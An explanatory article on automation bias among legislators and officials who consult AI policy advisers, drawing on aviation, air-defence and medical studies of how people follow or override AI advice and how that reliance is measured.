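# Automation bias among legislators and officials who consult AI policy advisers

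## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a transport ministry official asks an AI system whether to close a rural railway line, and it recommends closure because passenger numbers fell by a third last year. Her staff have told her in a memo that repairs shut the line for four months of that year. She shows automation bias if she closes the line without opening the memo, or if she reads it, finds nothing wrong with it and closes the line anyway. The term also covers the less visible failure of missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

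Psychologists studied the bias in automated cockpits in the 1990s, and later researchers looked for it in hospitals, courts and public offices. A more recent setting is the use of AI policy advisers, which are AI systems that officials or legislators ask for analysis, options, drafts or recommendations on public policy. Today these are usually chatbots built on language models. Very few researchers have run experiments on ministers, legislators or senior officials, so most evidence about their deference to AI comes from other people doing other tasks. How well that evidence applies to them depends partly on what the experimenters counted as too much deference.

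The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on general-purpose AI, and its advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and reports that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. In one of its examples, which is close to the work of a ministry, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the model's opinions, both in the text and in their own views. According to the report, the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

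### Errors of commission and omission

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a NASA-funded project from the late 1990s, separates two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the official closes the line. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose she asks the system for the legal risks in a draft bill and it lists five of the six. It is an omission error if nobody looks for the sixth because the list seemed complete.

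Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an error shared with a machine counts as bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. They mean evidence that a person with the expertise her role requires could, with effort, have recognised as contradicting the system. A file that would take weeks to find does not count. They also suggest excluding errors made under an unreasonable workload. By that standard, a minister with forty submissions to clear in an evening may be overworked rather than biased, and the remedy would be fewer submissions.

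Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence and strong when she has taken it in and follows the system anyway. An official who follows the system without opening her staff's contrary memo is negligent. If she reads the memo and still follows the system, she has treated it as a better authority than her staff and herself.

### Why people follow wrong advice

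Researchers have offered two explanations for automation bias. People may believe the machine is superior and so trust it more than its record warrants. They may also accept its answer to avoid the effort of checking it.

Skitka tested whether people prefer computers even when checking the other evidence takes no effort. She asked 70 students to imagine a plane in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The students answered 18 questions, each giving different reliability figures for the two sources, and chose which engine to shut down. A general preference for machines would have produced a positive average on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). The average was 0.01, and most students went with whichever source was more reliable, though some consistently leaned one way or the other. Skitka concluded that people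 who make commission errors mostly fail to look at the other evidence. Unlike these students, officials don't get exact reliability figures for a memo and an AI recommendation.

Other evidence suggests that people defer to AI because they believe it is superior. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants judged from a partner's past choices whether that partner would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Laziness does not easily explain this, because the participants had already weighed the evidence and reached a view.

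Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who are unsure of their own judgment are not always right to defer to a system. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges a gig worker creditworthy, but the scoring system gives the opposite result. She knows that its data include too few gig workers, but follows it because it has usually been right. In their view, her low confidence does not excuse her, since she had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

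A large recent experiment gives some support to both explanations. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of company greenhouse-gas emissions and asked whether the figure given with each was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures, including the errors, but presented them as "according to the AI". The half of participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as one would expect if effort matters. Attitudes mattered too. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who thought well of AI and automation missed more errors than the sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

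It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect. This result fits poorly with a statement by Bengio and colleagues, who cite this experiment, that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. The type of error made a large difference, which matters for policy advice because its flaws are seldom spelling mistakes. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

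People also err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. An influential 2015 paper found people less forgiving of an algorithm's errors than of a human's, while a 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from an algorithm. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a later meta-analysis that tries to reconcile these findings by proposing that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) estimates from 440 measured effects that average aversion among consumers is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and stresses how much it depends on context. These findings do not support a blanket prediction that officials will defer to AI or that they will resist it.

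### Measuring reliance

People's stated trust in an AI system is a poor guide to whether they defer to it too much. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a donation decision after chatting with a language model or with another person. They preferred the model as an adviser, but donations did not differ between the two groups, or from those of people who had received no advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and likewise warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

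Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations that they override. A cruder measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, but an official might have made the same decision without any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where the person's first judgment and the advice differ. Giving up a correct judgment for wrong advice is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong judgment despite correct advice is under-reliance.

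This method needs a record of the first judgment, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. So most of the participants had thought about the question before they saw any advice, unlike a busy official who opens the chatbot first.

Where the answer is a number, researchers usually measure weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

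weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an official first estimates that a scheme will cost 40 million, the AI estimates 60 million, and she settles on 55 million, her weight on advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates, and 1 that she adopted the AI's estimate.

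Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, cite a meta-analysis with a mean weight of 0.39, so people on average stay closer to their own view. That mean does not describe a typical person, because many people either keep their own estimate or fully adopt the adviser's. It can also hide selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits what one already believes. Recent figures for AI are similar. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting task. Another method of calculation gives the human expert a weight of 0.55 in the same experiment, so small differences between studies mean little.

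Most such experiments have low stakes and no audience. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television game show in which 49 contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day, for prizes of up to 100,000 kroner. Contestants could ask family, celebrities or viewers from their home town for an estimate. They gave this advice an average weight of 0.58, well above the laboratory figure, but their estimates hardly improved. The advice came from people rather than AI, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik cannot separate the effect of the audience from that of the money or the difficulty of the questions. Still, contestants who ask for help with hard questions in public resemble ministers more than students in a laboratory do.

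Whether an official gives an adviser's estimate too much weight depends on how accurate each of them is. When two people are equally accurate, the average of their estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so a weight of 0.5 would suit an official and an adviser of equal skill. If the adviser is much better, even 0.75 may be too low.

### Why agreement does not prove bias

The same difficulty arises with yes-or-no questions. Suppose two officials each answer 100 of them with the help of an adviser that is right on 90. The first always follows the adviser and gets 90 right. The second reads every recommendation critically. He catches 6 of the 10 errors but also overrides 9 correct answers, so he gets 90 − 9 + 6 = 87 right.

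| | Always follows | Overrides 15 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 10% |
| Questions right | 90 | 87 |

Over-reliance was 100% for the official who always agreed with the AI and 40% for the one who overrode it 15 times, but his accuracy was also lower. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and only 6 of his 15 were. Because nine in ten recommendations were correct, a critical reader had far more opportunities to reject a correct one than to catch an error. Frequent agreement therefore does not by itself prove bias. The official who always agreed may have known that she could not tell the ten errors from the correct recommendations. She was biased only if she could have found evidence that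 those ten were wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that in published experiments, people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet when researchers counted the mistakes, most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations. The paper defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and the right level of reliance as the one that gives the highest expected score.

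Their method separates two faults in the critical official's decisions. Suppose his own first answers differed from the adviser's on 30 questions, including all ten that the adviser got wrong, and that a perfect reader of the evidence could have spotted every error. That reader would override the adviser 10 times, follow it on the other 20 questions, and score 100. Anyone who overrides 15 times can at best catch all ten errors and spoil five correct answers, for a score of 95. The official overrode 15 times and scored 87, so he lost five points by overriding too often and eight by overriding in the wrong places. He still over-relies by the usual measure, because he accepted four errors, but he under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, because he followed the adviser in 15 of the 30 disagreements and should have done so in 20.

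Real experiments show similar trade-offs. Skitka gave half of 80 students an automated aid for a simulated flight task. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. The students with the aid still gave more correct responses over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 against 83.68. In the emissions experiment, participants who had to type in corrections missed more errors but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and Beck and colleagues found no difference once they controlled for personal characteristics.

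Counting right answers gives every question equal weight, even though some matter more than others. If one of the six errors that the critical official caught would have closed a hospital, his 87 right answers may be worth more than his colleague's 90. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs partly for this reason. The comparison also depends on the adviser's accuracy. With an adviser that is right on 98 questions, a critical reader has only two errors to find. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that the errors of more capable systems are harder to detect because their answers are more convincing.

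### How policy decisions differ

All these calculations require a correct answer to compare decisions against. In a cockpit or a clinic there usually is one, such as whether an engine is on fire. But whether to close a railway line depends on how much a village's access to work is worth to the taxpayer, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about that. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures don't work in such cases. The measures also fail because a chatbot rarely gives a single recommendation. It may set out arguments for both options, and an official may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion, or keep only its way of framing the problem. In a long conversation, nobody can tell when she took the advice.

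A more modest test is whether the official ends up better informed than she would have been without the AI adviser. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares language models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian bills, and raises the question of whether such advisers reduce or amplify legislators' lack of information. This test is easier to apply than one of whether a vote was correct, but it doesn't measure what the legislator does with the information.

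The next difficulty is that feedback on policy advice is slow and unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcomes, days or weeks later if necessary. But the effects of closing a railway line take years to appear, and by then a recession or a new road may have caused half of the changes in the district. Nobody can observe the same district with the line open for comparison. In the example of the 100 questions, someone had marked the answers and knew that the adviser was right on 90. An official has no such figure for most of the advice she receives, so she cannot easily learn when to override it or check the adviser's calibration, meaning the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

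The experiments also test one person using an AI alone. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. In a ministry, staff work between the AI adviser and the minister. They may catch an error before it reaches her. They may also paste the AI's conclusion into a memo without naming its source, so that a minister who compares the memo with her own chatbot's answer believes that two independent sources agree. Or they may leave out evidence that contradicts the AI. In that case the minister is not biased by the definition of Jovchevski and colleagues, because the evidence was never available to her, but the ministry as a whole has made the error that the term describes. A measure that compares one person's first and final judgments will miss this error.

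Finally, officials and legislators answer for their decisions in public, which could make them more careful. Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation. But it also matters whether people still feel responsible. In Skitka's flight task, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Public accountability can also give officials a reason to defer to an AI adviser. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour well but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias. An official who follows an AI adviser to protect herself does not overrate it, so better information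 about its error rate would not give her a reason to stop.

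## Pilots and air-defence crews

By 1990, American air accident investigators had cited the misuse of checklists as a factor in several crashes. One proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that would keep track of skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that this could create new problems, and they tested crews in a simulated engine emergency. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 75% of the crews whose checklist sensed the aircraft's condition automatically mistakenly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Kathleen Mosier later worked with Skitka on a series of studies of what they called automation bias.

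People also miss things on their instruments when no computer is helping them. To find out how much automation adds to these misses, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared responses to the same events with and without an aid in the simulated flight task with 80 students, published in 1999.

### Students with an automated aid

Each student sat alone at a computer for eight flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own plane, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid in one corner of the screen that announced these events and gave instructions for responding.

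The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes, but that the map and the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the six unannounced events | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six false instructions | 65% | not applicable |
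| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |

The researchers counted any response to the six unannounced events, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. This is partly why the students without the aid scored so much better on those six than on the other 88. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain these errors. On average the students thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Nor did the aid make their work easier, since they found the task as hard as students without it did and tracked the target no better. Students who thought the aid gave more false instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Those with more faith in the aid therefore tended to make more errors, although Skitka's report interprets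 this result the opposite way. The correlation may only mean that students who checked the gauges noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed results like these to limited attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people withdraw it from the one a machine seems to be handling. They found this in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

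### Professional pilots

Professional pilots also made commission errors. In one trial they flew a simulated route with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet Aviation Today reports that in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

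Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. So a pilot's sincere account that she checked the other indicators is weak evidence that she did. The same caution would apply to an official who recalls weighing her staff's memo against the AI's advice.

A more recent experiment is closer to policy work because its decisions mostly had no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots a tablet app that helped them choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. For half of the pilots, it also recommended airports. In one scenario, a power cut had closed Hamburg, and the app recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good ground connections. But the app did not account for traffic. Many other planes bound for Hamburg would also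 divert to Hanover, and the airport had filled up in the real event on which the scenario was based.

All 16 pilots who saw this recommendation also came up with their own options. In a second scenario, where a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the open sea, only three of the 16 did. Urgency or the shortage of airports within reach may explain the difference. The pilots had advantages that officials usually lack. They had learned a routine for listing options and weighing the risks of each, and the researchers had told them exactly which factors the app considered.

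On at least five occasions a pilot changed the app's criteria to see how the recommendations would change. Some did this because the app had left out the airport they favoured, and those who managed to get it recommended took that as confirmation. One pilot couldn't get his airport recommended, so he thought further about his decision. An official can do the same with a chatbot by rewording her question until it gives the answer she favours. She may then mistake her own opinion for a second one.

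Some evidence from other fields also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did tasks that matched their real work. Four found no automation bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it than studies of other participants. The survey suggests that crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, have little incentive to review an AI's recommendations. Experience may therefore reduce the bias, at least when people have a reason to check, but the false fire alert shows that experience doesn't reliably prevent it.

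Relying on automation can also erode skill. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discuss the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall, although the computer warned them of it. Many other alerts made the situation hard to understand, and critics argued that pilots had become too dependent on automation to fly well without it. An official who stops reading evidence for herself could likewise become worse at judging an AI's summary of it.

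### Accountability and a second crew member

One possible remedy is to hold people accountable, but when Mosier and colleagues did this with professional pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord, both for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it may be that careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable.

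In a later experiment, imposed accountability worked better on students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for seems to matter. A manager who asks only whether a briefing arrived on time gives her staff little reason to check its contents.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested another remedy, adding a second crew member, in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They had 48 students do the flight task alone and another 96 do it in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other watched for events and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task.

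The researchers also told some students that they must verify everything the aid told them to do, and for half of the students they added the word "Verify" to each of its messages. According to Skitka, neither measure reduced errors. Students who were told about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who were told only that they could check. Explaining automation bias did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a false instruction at least gives people something to check.

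The students in each pair were of equal standing, but a co-pilot is junior to the captain. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* examined serious safety events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020. In most of them, the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. Researchers had described this pattern in the 1990s, and teamwork training has not removed it. These events had many causes besides automation, but a junior official who doubts an AI answer her minister has just read out is in much the same position as the co-pilot.

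### Air defence in the US Army and Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army and the US Navy, which use similar air-defence systems differently. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both have three modes. In the first, operators identify each contact themselves. In the second, the system identifies threats, but operators decide whether to fire. In the third, the system fires unless somebody stops it.

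Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot's good performance in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of them involved coalition aircraft and killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode. It had misidentified a target, and a human operator confirmed the decision to fire.

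The Navy relied more on its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. But crews can also err by disregarding a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

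The comparison shows how an organisation can build deference into its routines without anyone choosing to defer in a particular case. Ministries face a similar choice of default. Staff can write their own advice and then ask an AI to criticise it, or let the AI write the advice and approve it unless something looks wrong. But the military evidence comes from a handful of accidents, not from an experiment like the one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which West Point cadets did an aircraft-identification task. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show how that crew had learned to treat the system.

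The Navy's approach does not prevent crews from trusting their equipment too much either, as a recent accident shows. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another AEGIS cruiser, shot down an American fighter jet returning to its aircraft carrier and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators who had just come on shift did not know that the ship's friend-or-foe system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for enemy cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

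This resembles an omission error, because the system did not mark the jets as friendly and the crew did not identify them from other evidence. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets. But vigilance that night was only part of the problem. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of equipment failures that the carrier's strike group had left largely unaddressed. The captain had also lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes.

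### How an official's work compares

Workload carries over most directly to officials. The students had to steer while they watched the gauges, and an official may have to judge an AI's advice between two meetings, with a dozen other files waiting. The official's AI adviser, like the students', is usually right, so most checks will turn up no errors and the official will be tempted to stop checking.

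Time pressure is less comparable, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds or minutes to decide, whereas most policy decisions allow days. Officials may be nearly as rushed in a security crisis or a late-night negotiation, but it isn't clear that haste would make them defer more to an AI adviser. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that some studies found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less.

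Officials are accountable too, but few have to show that they looked for evidence against the advice they followed. The experiments with students suggest that holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias, so a ministry might benefit from reviewing how its officials reached a decision soon after they made it.

Pilots also practise regularly in simulators, where instructors can stage a failure and see who notices. Few ministries have an equivalent, but they could create one by planting errors in practice briefings. They could also teach the short lesson on automation bias that reduced the students' commission errors.

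The largest difference is in the evidence people can use to check the machine. The students could read their gauges at a glance and knew that the gauges were always right. An official may need several days and a statistician to check an AI's forecast of rail traffic, so she is probably less likely to check than the students were. If the AI contradicts her staff's memo, she also can't assume that the AI is wrong, because the mistake may be in the memo.

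## Doctors given wrong advice

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a breast scan can't check it against a gauge she knows to be right. She has to interpret the image herself, and she may be wrong. In this respect, medicine is closer to policy work than the simulated flights were. Researchers have also studied the use of AI advice more in doctors than in any other experts. As early as 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. Recent trials have tested doctors with language models, the kind of AI that officials now consult.

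### Mammograms with planted errors

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). With each image came a suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

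| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of them wrong.

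The table compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but includes none made without a suggestion. The radiologists would probably have misread some of the 12 images anyway, so the wrong suggestions did not cause all of these errors. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of the 40 images, which is a high error rate for a medical product.

A smaller experiment found that long experience gave better protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group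 made only 30 such readings, so the last result is weak evidence that long experience makes a reader immune.

It isn't clear that the doctors in these experiments erred because the advice came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. In Klingbeil's experiment on cooperation, by contrast, only the advice labelled as AI had a significant effect. If officials respond as Gaube's doctors did, a human adviser who made the same mistakes as the AI would mislead them just as much.

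### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

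Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

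After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points for reasoning and 18 points for the first-choice diagnosis. These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the doctors' reasoning scores were about 28 points lower in those cases.

Twenty hours of training did not prevent the bias, even though the course covered critical evaluation and using the AI was optional. The training may have reduced the bias, but the trial could not show this because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it could not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

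In a trial reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients who might have acute respiratory failure. When they saw wrong predictions from an AI, they were significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. They treated more patients who did not need treatment and missed more who did.

The researchers also tried withholding the wrong predictions. This restored much of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians became more likely to fail to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error. Clinicians who had already used AI in their practice did not show this increase.

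*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined errors that a language model made on its own. It compared 46 doctors' answers to medical questions with and without the model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right gave up their answer about 35% of the time (over-reliance). When the model was right, doctors who had been wrong rejected the correction about 36% of the time (under-reliance). Accuracy still rose because cases where the doctor had been wrong and the model was right outnumbered the reverse.

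Citations made a large difference. Three doctors rated whether the sources that the model cited supported its answer.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken doctors who adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors who were right and resisted its wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Answers with supporting citations may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who treats a citation as proof. A source can support a wrong answer, for instance because it is out of date, and reading it will then confirm the reader's mistake. An official who asks a chatbot what a rail scheme will cost could be misled by an accurate reference to an outdated estimate.

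### The cost of ignoring good advice

Doctors who resist advice can also harm their patients, and the harm grows as AI gets better. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that makes diagnoses by coordinating a simulated panel of medical experts. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how the system is tested. The AI starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A second program answers from the full case record and invents a realistic result for any test the record lacks. When the AI commits to a diagnosis, a third program scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

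EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the doctors 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study with a smaller gap, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

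The Microsoft study compared the AI with individual general physicians, not with teams of specialists, and involved no real patients. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system on patients in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital. The published comparison shows how much better the AI's diagnoses were than the doctors' own, but researchers would have to let doctors consult the AI to learn how much their diagnoses would improve.

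*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, half of whom had access to a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors who could consult it gained little of its advantage.

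Later trials gave doctors more help in using the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians work with an AI designed as a collaborator, which gave its opinion either before or after they gave theirs. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), neither clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also reports that in a trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 took longer and did better than doctors without it, but did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

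These results fit a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than today's, but the clinicians in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also did not clearly beat a stronger AI.

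*AI Consilium* summarises a meta-analysis of language models in medicine. The meta-analysis uses a less demanding test of the combination, comparing clinicians who have a language model with clinicians who don't. The first group did better on average on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied a lot between studies, and researchers may have been less likely to publish disappointing results.

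### When the advice is nearly always right

Experiments that plant errors give doctors wrong advice far more often than a good system would. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors examined lung tissue with and without an AI that was wrong in 2.3% of cases. Of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with the AI, 477 corrected a mistake they had made without it, and only 32 replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

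The trial also shows that counting shared errors can easily exaggerate the bias. The AI was wrong 120 times, and the doctor's diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of those cases. In 81 of the 93, the doctor had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Counting all 93 as over-reliance would give a rate of 78%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, would count them all, because it classifies any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

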